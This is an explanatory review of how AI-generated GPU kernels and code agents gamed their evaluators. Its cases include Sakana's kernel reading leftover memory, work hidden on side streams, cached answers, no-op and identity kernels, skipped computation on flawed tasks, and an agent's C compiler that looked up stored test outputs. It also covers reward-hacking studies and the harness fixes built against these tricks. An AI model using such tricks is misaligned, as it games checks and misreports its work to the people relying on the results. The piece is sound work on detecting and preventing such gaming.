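The claim of much larger gains relied on a few extreme results. Sakana AI advertised on its project page speedups of up to 381 times on instance normalization, which rescales a network's intermediate values, and 147 times on multiplying lower triangular matrices.

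### How a kernel that did no work could pass

A lower triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but if both are lower triangular, skipping the zeros reduces this to about n³/6. A kernel that skipped them all and was otherwise as efficient as Nvidia's routine would be about six times as fast. To be 147 times as fast, it would also have to be about 24 times as efficient. That speedup should have looked suspicious, especially since Lange and colleagues found matrix multiplication hard to speed up.

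The exploit depended on how PyTorch reuses memory. Allocating GPU memory is slow, so when a program frees an array, PyTorch keeps the memory and reuses it for a later request of a suitable size. By default, it doesn't erase the old contents, which is normally harmless because a kernel overwrites them with its own results.

Sakana's harness ran the PyTorch reference first and the candidate second. If the candidate received memory that still held the right answer, it could return that answer without computing anything.

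The KernelBench reference for multiplying lower triangular matrices can leave a correct answer in freed memory. It multiplies the two matrices, then makes a copy of the product with everything above the diagonal set to zero. For example, if the first matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) and the second has rows (1, 0) and (4, 2), their product has rows (2, 0) and (13, 6). The product is already zero above the diagonal, so the copy is identical. The harness keeps the copy for the comparison, while PyTorch frees the memory that holds the original product.

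The candidate now allocates an array of the same size and may receive that memory. If it writes nothing to the array, its output still has rows (2, 0) and (13, 6), and the comparison finds no difference. The harness checks that the numbers are right, but not that the candidate computed them. The measured time is very short because the candidate skipped the multiplication.

A programmer who posts on X as main_horse exposed the problem by changing the order in which the PyTorch code and the kernel ran. The kernel passed when it ran second but failed when it ran first, because the correct answer was not yet in memory. A genuine kernel passes in either order because it fills in every entry of its output.

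The kernel, probably the one for lower triangular matrices, had a claimed speedup of about 150x. According to main_horse, it was about three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, fixed a bug in its code and also found that it then ran about three times slower. Beyer pointed out that Sakana had missed a warning sign. Its two benchmarks of the kernel gave wildly different results, although the same work on the same machine should take about the same time.

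### Sakana's response

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Sakana admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". Sakana apologised and began revising its paper. The revised version credits main_horse, describes a more robust harness and changes "a number of cases" to "a small percentage of cases", without giving a count.

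Lange and colleagues' revised paper no longer includes the speedups of 381 and 147, but its medians and its count of 186 successful tasks are the same as on the project page. A few falsely high speedups have little effect on a median, so the figures may match because the exploit was rare, but it is also possible that nobody recalculated them.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave a much lower estimate in a Nikkei Asia report listed under Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. He said preliminary results pointed to gains of 10 to 100 percent, or kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch.

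Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, described the exploit but still expected at least one AI-optimised CUDA kernel to be in wide use by the end of the year.

### Correct answers to flawed tasks

Even with the harness repaired, some KernelBench tasks allow shortcuts that produce the right output without the intended work. The revised paper still highlights three tasks with speedups above 50x, and Sakana later listed all three as flawed.

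One of them multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. This only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which takes about 17 million multiplications for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The PyTorch reference fills in all the zeros and does a general matrix multiplication, which takes about 69 billion.

Sakana's kernel skipped the zeros and ran 57 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. It gives the right answer for every input, and the speedup is real. But a programmer could get much of it by changing one line of the PyTorch code, so the result mainly measures how inefficient the reference was.

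The second task processes a three-dimensional array through several steps, including an average over channels and then a softmax over channels, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The average leaves only one number x at each position, so the softmax gives eˣ/eˣ = 1 for any input. The final steps turn this 1 into tanh(1), about 0.76, times a fixed scaling factor.

A kernel that Sakana later published takes this shortcut and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its code still contains the loops for the first step, a convolution, but the output doesn't depend on their result, so the compiler can remove them. Someone skimming the code could easily think the kernel does the convolution.

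The third task applies group normalisation and then averages the result. Group normalisation subtracts the average of each group of numbers and divides by a measure of their spread. For 3, 5 and 10, the subtraction gives −3, −1 and 4, which sum to zero, and the division doesn't change that. With the layer's standard initial settings, the final average is therefore always zero apart from rounding. A kernel that returned zeros would pass, but it could give wrong answers in a trained network, where the settings are different.

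Running the candidate before the reference would not expose these shortcuts, because the reference produces the same output as the candidate. Fixing them requires changing the task, its settings or the baseline.

The baseline can also be misleading for ordinary tasks. Sakana's kernel for layer normalisation, a common step in language models, ran 7.84 times as fast as standard PyTorch but only 0.69 times as fast as code from PyTorch's own compiler, so a user would have done better to turn on the compiler.

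Lange and colleagues write that they kept the benchmark unchanged to simplify comparison with earlier results, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already filtered out trivial and abnormal tasks. They also report checking their top kernels for trivial or exploitative code, but they evidently did not exclude speedups just because the task was trivial.

### robust-kbench

In September 2025 Sakana published a more careful benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). To show why it was needed, they first ran an updated version of their system, with newer language models, on the 200 KernelBench tasks that are single operations or short combinations of them. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks they considered contaminated,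 where fake speedups ranged from about 50 to 120 times.

A task counted as contaminated if it met any of these conditions:

- all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where a small numerical tolerance can hide large relative errors;
- its outputs hardly changed when the random inputs or the network's settings changed;
- its outputs were nearly uniform along some dimension;
- a language model judged that the reference was inefficient or did redundant work.

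The filter removed 88 of the 200 tasks, 62 of them solely on the language model's judgement, and some of those 62 may have contained useful optimisations. But a few extreme results can dominate an average. If the kernels with speedups of 51 and 124 that Lange and colleagues give as examples came from this run, dropping those two would lower a simple average from 3.13 to about 2.28. The figure of 1.49 is probably a better guide to the system's ability, but it depends on which tasks one counts as flawed and which as genuine opportunities for optimisation.

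The new benchmark uses components of real neural networks, such as parts of the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Its harness tests each kernel with several input sizes and initial settings, which makes it harder to pass by returning a constant that is right for only one configuration. It also measures running time in several ways. Some tasks include the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a network during training. The original system covered only the forward pass.

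Sakana also added three specialised language-model checkers, which look for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results before the harness runs the kernels. Their accuracy ranged from 73 to 82 percent. The search generates eight candidates per round, and the four with the most approvals go on to the GPU, where they have to pass the usual tests. A mistaken approval wastes some computing time but doesn't make a wrong kernel count as correct. With the checkers, the share of valid forward kernels rose from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent.

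On robust-kbench, the best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and the gains for backward kernels were smaller. Some of these gains were specific to the input size used in the search. A ResNet kernel kept its advantage on other sizes, but kernels for layer normalisation and one simple network layer lost speed. Testing correctness on several sizes doesn't prevent this loss, because the search optimised speed for only one size.

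### What an audit found in the archive

In March 2026 a team at Nvidia examined the archive that Sakana had released, to compare it with their own system on 59 KernelBench problems (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*). Two of the problems had no kernel marked correct. For each of the other 57, a language model reviewed the kernels marked correct, from fastest to slowest, until it accepted one or none were left.

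The reviewer could reject a kernel for gaming the benchmark, for example by skipping part of the computation. It also rejected kernels that only called PyTorch's existing functions. Such kernels can be valid and useful, but Hari and colleagues wanted to measure the ability to write new ones.

| Result of the audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems with at least one kernel marked correct | 57 |
| Kernels reviewed | 450 |
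| Problems where the reviewer accepted a kernel | 52 |
| Accepted kernels with no issues | 28 |
| Accepted kernels with minor issues | 24 |
| Problems where it rejected every kernel | 5 |

The reviewer thus rejected 398 of 450 kernels, or 88 percent, but this isn't the share of the fastest kernels that were bad. On the five problems where the reviewer rejected everything, it went through the whole list of kernels marked correct. The archive averages about 70 of these per task, so those five problems could account for some 350 of the rejections. Hari and colleagues don't report how many of the 57 fastest kernels failed, but at least five must have, or about 9 percent, and the number could be much higher.

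The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13. In a geometric mean, a kernel that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast cancel out, so this figure is not directly comparable with the average of 1.49 in Sakana's September paper. The 1.49 figure also came from a newer system and different tasks. Both figures fall within Ha's range of 1.1 to 2.

The audit relied on a language model that only read the code, so it could have missed subtle bugs or rejected sound kernels. Hari and colleagues used Sakana's reported speedups without rerunning the kernels, and they had an interest in the comparison because they were presenting a rival system. But the low average is hard to explain if the archive contained many genuine tenfold gains on these problems.

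### ShinkaEvolve: the same company with other evaluators

Sakana's next evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, also keeps an archive of programs and uses several language models to write new ones. One of its first tests, in September 2025, was packing 26 circles into a square. AlphaEvolve had raised the record sum of radii from 2.634 to 2.635. Sakana reported that ShinkaEvolve found a slightly better packing after about 150 candidate programs.

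A packing of 26 circles consists of 78 numbers, the two center coordinates and the radius of each circle. Checking it means confirming that every circle lies within the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. The check takes a few lines of code, needs no GPU, and doesn't depend on what was in the computer's memory beforehand.

A small numerical tolerance does little harm here. If the evaluator allows circles to overlap each other or the edge of the square by up to 10⁻⁷, reducing every radius by 10⁻⁷ makes the packing exactly valid and lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.0000026. But in Georgiev and colleagues' polygon problem, a tolerance allowed AlphaEvolve to propose polygons that no small correction would turn into a solution.

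A badly written evaluator can give impossible scores even on a geometric problem, as Ishibashi and colleagues' results on this problem showed. But anyone who has the 78 numbers can recheck a claimed record in seconds, while checking a claimed kernel speedup requires a similar GPU and a harness without the original flaw.

Sakana AI also used ShinkaEvolve on a task scored by speed, at the 2025 ICFP programming contest. The team had written a program that turned a contest problem into a list of logical conditions for a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy them all. ShinkaEvolve rewrote the program to make the solver run faster. After 320 trials, costing about $60, the solver ran ten times as fast. When a solver finds an answer, a short program can check it against the original problem, so a faulty rewrite is easier to catch than a kernel that returns leftover memory.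 This check doesn't verify the tenfold speedup, which Sakana timed itself.

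## Repairing GPU kernel evaluation after Sakana

Sakana's harness let a kernel return an answer that the reference had left in memory. Teams that later trained and tested language models on GPU kernels guarded against this and soon found other exploits. Most of them break one of four assumptions that a harness makes:

| Assumption | How a kernel can break it |
|---|---|
| The timer sees all the work | Do the work where the timer isn't looking, or after it has stopped |
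| The output is freshly computed | Save an earlier answer and return it again |
| The kernel replaces the reference | Call the PyTorch function and add a kernel that does nothing useful |
| The test inputs represent real ones | Skip a step that makes no difference to the test inputs |

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 tasks from 124 AI models, and ran an automated optimiser on it. Their checks rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5 percent, for such exploits. They sort the exploits by technique into three families: running work concurrently, saving state between runs and manipulating the environment. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was calculating in a lower precision than the task required. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer and 67 reused saved answers.

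### Work that the timer misses

A program can send work to a GPU through several queues, called streams, which run in parallel. KernelBench's harness placed start and end markers in the main stream and measured the time between them. If a kernel sent its work to a second stream, the main stream reached the end marker almost immediately. The harness then waited for every stream to finish before comparing the outputs, so the outputs were correct when it checked them.

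Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this exploit in *CUDA-L1* while training a language model by reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as the reward. Of the model's 250 kernels, 82 used the exploit, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. They changed the harness so that the main stream reaches the end marker only after waiting for any streams the kernel has created. With this and other repairs, the final system had an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

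The repair works only if the harness accounts for every stream. Lin and colleagues also found work hidden in background threads, and one kernel that misused a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay. The kernel ran during the recording and wrote correct results to the output, but the recording didn't capture it, so each timed replay did nothing.

Lin and colleagues' harness bans extra streams, counts threads, and compares the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run to check whether a kernel has replaced them. The ban also excludes some legitimate kernels, but the researchers accept this because large kernels rarely gain much from using several streams.

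A kernel can also postpone the work until after the timer stops. Li and colleagues describe code that returns a matrix-like object, which does the multiplication only when the correctness test reads it. A harness can prevent this by accepting only ordinary arrays that already have memory allocated.

### Saved answers

A harness runs each kernel many times to get a stable measurement, so a kernel can save its first answer and return it on later runs. Some kernels in the CUDA-L1 project looked up saved answers by the memory address of the input. This should have failed whenever an old address held new numbers, but in a few cases the saved answer was close enough to the correct one to pass.

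Lin and colleagues test correctness on several sets of random inputs. Before each timed run, they also copy the inputs to an address 256 bytes further on, so a kernel can't use the address to look up answers. But the copy contains the same numbers, so a kernel could in principle recognise an input by a few of its values. Generating new numbers for every timed run and checking some of those outputs would prevent this, but would slow the evaluation. Lin and colleagues instead use a language model to check each submission for caching that the other checks might miss.

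### Kernels that leave the work to PyTorch

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) shows why a weak model may learn to copy the reference PyTorch code. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A copy therefore scores about 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model writes itself scores only 0.8 if it runs half as fast as PyTorch. The researchers' first model, with 7 billion parameters, often failed to write correct kernels, so copies were likely to be the only answers that earned a reward, and training reinforced them.

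After the switch to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, genuine kernels were more likely to earn a reward, but some hacking continued. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, the model would combine only easy steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and leave a compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

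Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, report six hacks from their work at the company Makora. They trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. Their first defence is static analysis, which examines code without running it. Starting from the function that the harness calls, a program follows every name in the code and checks that at least one custom kernel is among them. The last column of this table follows from that description:

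| Hack | What the code does | Does static analysis catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation directly | Yes, if there is no other kernel |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result | No |
| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one | No |
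| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | No |

For the rest, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge, giving it a list of known hacks and a category for new ones. Since they are training the same model, the judge may miss some of the hacks that the trained model produces.

Li and colleagues use a judge only when the reward jumps suddenly, and show it the three most similar hacks from a database. They also cap unusually high rewards, which keeps one exploit from dominating training even if the judge misses it.

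Hari and colleagues examine a log of the kernels that ran and reject a program if all of them came from standard libraries. This catches ghost optimisations, but an identity kernel still passes because the program runs one custom kernel.

These bans suit a benchmark of kernel-writing ability, but an engineer who only wants a fast program should often keep Nvidia's library routines.

### Flawed tasks and predictable inputs

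Repairing the harness does not fix flawed tasks like those behind some of Sakana's speedups. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford lab behind the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that METR removed 43 of the original tasks. METR's criteria overlapped with those Sakana later used for robust-kbench, but also covered networks that carried information from one run to the next.

Removing a task prevents every exploit of its flaw but can discard a useful test. The Stanford group instead repaired most of the flawed tasks, and it kept some that METR had objected to because real networks contain similar operations. It also enlarged many tasks that had run in microseconds, where kernel startup time could dominate the measurement. The ReLU task's runtime, for example, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100.

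Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a few flawed tasks still in the set they used for *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark from Meta and Stanford. In one, a step replaces every positive number with zero and a later step replaces every negative number with zero, so the answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 skipped the computation in three such tasks and returned zeros, for apparent speedups of 34 to 235 times. Zhang and colleagues excluded all three. To look for others, they ran each reference implementation on different random inputs, at several scales and with the signs reversed, and checked whether the output ever changed.

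The ReLU task is sound, but its test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the array had the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a ReLU kernel for any other size. The reported speedup was 374 times.

Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests change the input values but keep the sizes fixed, because fast kernels often depend legitimately on knowing the sizes in advance. The tests use the original numbers, the same numbers multiplied separately by 3 and by 0.01, and the numbers with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught the ReLU kernel and the largest share of the other failures. Testing other sizes, as Sakana's robust-kbench does, would not expose the ReLU kernel, and neither would testing more random inputs between 0 and 1.

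The other two changes catch ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which can magnify rounding errors. It passed on the original inputs, but its output was off by as much as 0.24 on the larger ones. *KernelBench v0.1* also offers more varied random inputs, but users have to turn them on.

Low precision is harder to judge, because every harness has to allow some rounding. Lin and colleagues tightened their tolerances and accept lower precision if the result is still accurate enough. But a strict tolerance can also reject correct kernels that add many numbers in a different order from PyTorch. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose although the kernels hadn't improved, because the stricter test mostly excluded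 slow ones.

### The speed-of-light bound

A different kind of check asks whether a claimed time is physically possible. Any kernel must move its data and do its arithmetic, and the hardware limits how fast it can do either. The slower of the two gives a least possible time, which engineers call the speed of light:

least time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate).

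The ReLU task has about 1.61 billion numbers of 4 bytes each. A genuine kernel reads each number once and writes one result, so it moves about 12.9 billion bytes. The Nvidia H200 that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so the least possible time is

12.9 billion ÷ 4.8 trillion ≈ 0.0027 seconds, or 2.7 milliseconds.

A genuine 374-fold speedup would require PyTorch to take at least 374 × 2.7 milliseconds, or about one second. The Stanford group measured about 7 milliseconds for its enlarged ReLU task on the H100, which has slower memory. The claimed speedup is therefore impossible, and one can tell this without reading the kernel.

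Arithmetic usually limits the speed of large matrix multiplications. The Stanford group gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the 137 billion operations take at least 0.14 milliseconds, so any reported time below 0.14 milliseconds is suspect.

Hari and colleagues flag any kernel whose runtime is more than 10 percent below the bound, a margin that allows for measurement noise. They also give the calculation to a language-model reviewer to show what work a kernel should do. Without these checks and the check for programs that only call PyTorch, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high.

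The bound catches an exploit only when the reported time is below the least possible time. On the H100, the ReLU task needs at least 3.8 milliseconds, so if PyTorch takes 7, the bound would not catch a false speedup of 1.8. Much larger false speedups can pass when the reference is slow. Lin and colleagues found kernels that were 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than 10 times the least possible time. On such a task, the bound would not catch a false speedup of 100.

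A legitimate kernel can also run faster than a bound allows if the bound is based on wrong assumptions. Lin and colleagues calculate their bound from the sizes of the arrays and ignore the values, so a kernel that multiplies by a diagonal matrix and skips the zeros may finish sooner than the bound. Lower precision raises the peak arithmetic rate, so Hari and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic to avoid flagging legitimate kernels, but this assumption also makes their check more lenient. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation of the bound.

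### A fair baseline and hidden tests

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models with their stricter evaluation in May 2026. Each model had five tries per task, with no feedback between tries, and only its fastest correct kernel counted.

Their largest correction concerned the PyTorch baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have circuits called Tensor Cores that can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast using a slightly less precise number format called TF32. By default, PyTorch doesn't use TF32 for ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication, but users can turn it on with one line of code. A kernel that did nothing more than turn it on could therefore look like a major improvement over the default.

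| Tasks | GPT-5.5, original evaluation | GPT-5.5, fair baseline and hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Short combinations of operations | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| All tasks | 1.43 | 0.88 |

These are geometric means over the tasks GPT-5.5 solved, so a value of 0.88 indicates that its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. For combinations of operations, the new baseline alone reduced the mean from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the mean from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed. None of the other models did better overall.

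The kernels could still be useful despite an average below 1. GPT-5.5 beat the faster baseline on 53 percent of the tasks, and a user can keep PyTorch for the others.

### The kernels that still got through

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review 453 kernels that had passed all the tests and still beat PyTorch. The reviewers flagged 48 kernels between them but agreed on only six. After reading those six, the researchers judged four to be genuine hacks and two to be legitimate:

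| Task | Speedup | What the kernel did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, a measure of prediction error | 8.3 | Matched predictions with the wrong targets | Hack |
| Cumulative product | 4.3 | Stopped once the product reached zero | Hack |
| NetVLAD, an image-processing component | 1.1 | Divided by a constant instead of calculating a length | Hack |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 1.02 | Started from zeros instead of random numbers | Hack |
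| A convolution followed by five other steps | 2.2 | Assumed exactly 64 channels | Legitimate |
| A vision transformer | 1.7 | Assumed vectors of length 128 | Legitimate |

The hinge-loss kernel looks more like an indexing mistake than a deliberate trick. The task averages 1 − prediction × target over a table of predictions, counting negative results as zero. Each column has a target of +1 or −1, but the kernel assigned the targets to rows. Suppose the predictions are 0.2 and 0.8 in the first row and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second, with targets +1 and −1. The correct average is 1.1, but the kernel would return 1.0.

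The real table has more than a billion random predictions, and the errors almost cancel out. For the original inputs, the two averages typically differ by about 0.00001, far below the tolerance of 0.001. The hidden tests rescale the same random table, so they don't catch the mistake either. A table whose columns differed systematically would expose it.

The cumulative-product kernel is a stranger case because its output is correct for all finite inputs. It multiplies the numbers in a row one after another and records each intermediate product. Products of numbers between 0 and 1 soon become too small for the computer to represent and are rounded to zero. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance, so it can stop at that point. Zero times any finite number is zero, so a correctness test on finite inputs can't expose the shortcut. The measured speed is misleading, because the kernel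 would have to process the whole row if the products never reached zero. The harness would have to time kernels on different kinds of input to reveal this, but Zhang and colleagues timed them only on the original kind.

Four hacks out of 453 is probably an undercount. Only Claude flagged eight other kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as containing incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance. If that description is right, the evaluator wrongly accepted those eight as well.

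To fix the four hacks, the researchers removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels used the old shortcuts, but the evaluator's checks hadn't changed, so the old kernels would still pass. Hiding the inputs may also work less well in a long search, where scores from earlier rounds can reveal something about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying bug.

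These repairs make an exploitable evaluator much more useful, but not as reliable as an exact check. The Stanford group kept finding new exploits after it had patched the known ones, and the new ones were often harder to detect. It recommends carefully inspecting any kernel with a high score. Lin and colleagues require a person to review a kernel before it can become a new baseline.

### The speedups that remain

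Several groups still report real gains after their own repairs:

| System | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin, 100 tasks | Standard PyTorch | 1.10 (mean) |
| CUDA-L1, 250 tasks | Standard PyTorch | 1.42 (median) |
| CUDA-L1, 250 tasks | PyTorch's compiler | 1.72 (median) |
| Hari and colleagues' agent with GPT-5.2, 59 tasks | PyTorch | 2.85 (geometric mean) |
| Makora's agent, 264 tasks | PyTorch's compiler | 2.12 (geometric mean) |

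The figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks, chips and filters differ. CUDA-L1's average speedup of 3.12 includes a speedup of 64 on the diagonal-matrix task, which makes the median a better guide. Its median speedup was higher against the compiler than against standard PyTorch, so turning on the compiler doesn't always give a stronger baseline. Hari and colleagues' agent could use 16-bit arithmetic on tasks with 32-bit inputs, which may explain part of its gain. Makora sells kernel optimisation and measured its own agent.

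Still, these results suggest that a model can do better than the 0.88 in *KernelBench-Verified* when it can test and revise its kernels. The agent with GPT-5.2 had 40 attempts per task and got measurements after each. Makora's training of GPT-5 also helped, but it improved correctness more than speed. On single attempts, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7 to 77 percent, while the average speed rose from 0.73 to 0.81 times that of PyTorch's compiler.

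Many of the genuine gains come from reducing memory traffic. PyTorch computes one version of GELU, a function common in language models, with seven separate kernels. GPT-5.5 combined them into one, which ran 8.5 times as fast, used about half the memory and passed all the hidden tests.

Combining operations helps less when matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time. When Zhang and colleagues switched to 16-bit numbers, the multiplications became faster and memory traffic took up a larger share of the time. PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores for 16-bit numbers by default, so the kernels gained no advantage just by using them. After the switch, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on short combinations of operations.

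Lin and colleagues measured how much room for improvement is left. Their score is 0.5 for a kernel as fast as the baseline and 1 for one that reaches the speed-of-light bound, the physical limit on its speed. With the PyTorch reference as the baseline, their optimiser's median score was 0.732, so a typical kernel had closed about 63 percent of the gap between PyTorch and that limit.

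## Experiments that compare the score searched with a hidden score

People found most of the exploits described so far by noticing an implausible score. Researchers can measure exploitation more systematically by giving each candidate two scores. The search optimizes a public score, and researchers check whether each gain is real using a hidden score from tests closer to what users want.

### Hacking rate and hacking gap

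Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, applied this design to 43 GPU kernel tasks and ten programming-contest problems. The public score for a kernel was its speedup over PyTorch when run by itself. For the hidden score, the researchers put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured whether training became faster. The contest problems, from the ALE-Bench benchmark, require good approximate solutions to tasks such as scheduling and packing. For these problems, the public score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

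An optimisation counts as reward hacking if it improves the public score but not the hidden one. The hacking rate is the share of optimisations that do this. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the hidden improvement, each as a fraction of the starting performance. Here is an invented example with four kernels:

| Kernel | Public speedup | Hidden speedup | Hacking? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
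| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | No | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.9 | Yes | 2.0 − (−0.1) = 2.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | No | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

The hacking rate is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, and the average gap is 0.85. Most of Kernel A's gain disappears in training, but it doesn't count as hacking, so this loss affects only the average gap.

The researchers tested three models in five configurations, which differed only in whether and when the agent reviewed its own work. Each agent had 100 steps per run and three runs per task. Across all configurations, 73.8 percent of the kernel optimisations and 46.8 percent of the contest optimisations counted as hacking. These are the results without self-review:

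| Model | Kernels: rate | Kernels: gap | Contests: rate | Contests: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

On kernels, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often but had the largest average gap. The contest figures are much less certain because they come from only ten problems.

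The hacking rate is best read as a measure of how often the public score is misleading. The kernel rates don't mean that three quarters of the kernels were cheats. Some probably were, such as those that gain speed by turning off calculations needed for training. But the definition also covers a legitimate kernel that makes no measurable difference to training. If an operation takes up 1 percent of the training time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent, and a little extra overhead elsewhere can cancel that.

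### More steps and self-review

On the kernel tasks, longer searches made the public score more misleading. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a public gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a hidden gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. This difference between shares is not the same as the hacking rate. In some runs, the best public speedup kept growing without any hidden gain, which also widened the hacking gap. The researchers suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early and that later steps increasingly select candidates that only look better.

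The remedy they tested was retrospection. At certain points, the model looked through the history of the search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If so, later prompts included the warning. The table gives the hacking rate for each way of deciding when to do this:

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
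| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15 percent of steps and reviewing after each new best score both helped on kernels, but neither clearly helped on contest problems. The 15 percent result may be partly luck, since reviewing 10 or 20 percent of steps didn't help. Reviewing after each new best score makes more sense, because that is when an exploit would appear, but on contest problems it had the highest hacking rate of all. Retrospection doesn't change the score, so the search still favours whatever has a high public score.

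### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of larger programming tasks that the same group built next. The paper reprints the earlier study as an appendix, but the two studies use different tasks and define the gap differently. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joins them, groups the rows and filters the groups.

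The SpecBench gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Each of its features worked alone, but they didn't share the information needed to work together.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, whatever model they used. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden test scores rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though individual results vary widely around this trend. More search steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse.

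Stronger models had smaller gaps, whereas Ishibashi and colleagues found that only the stronger of their two models exploited the circle-packing evaluator. The two results probably concern different kinds of failure. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that failed in combination. More capable models are better at both making features work together and finding loopholes.

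A gap between visible and hidden scores can appear even without search against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Its original tests had included no such programs, so this looks more like an ordinary omission than reward hacking.

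Another C compiler in the study was plainly an exploit. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over a genuine compiler that the agent had written earlier in the same run, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones.

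Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combine features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points for one database task, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks. Better tests help more when an agent can do the work but the original tests didn't require it than when the work is too hard for the agent.

### How one exploit spreads through a population

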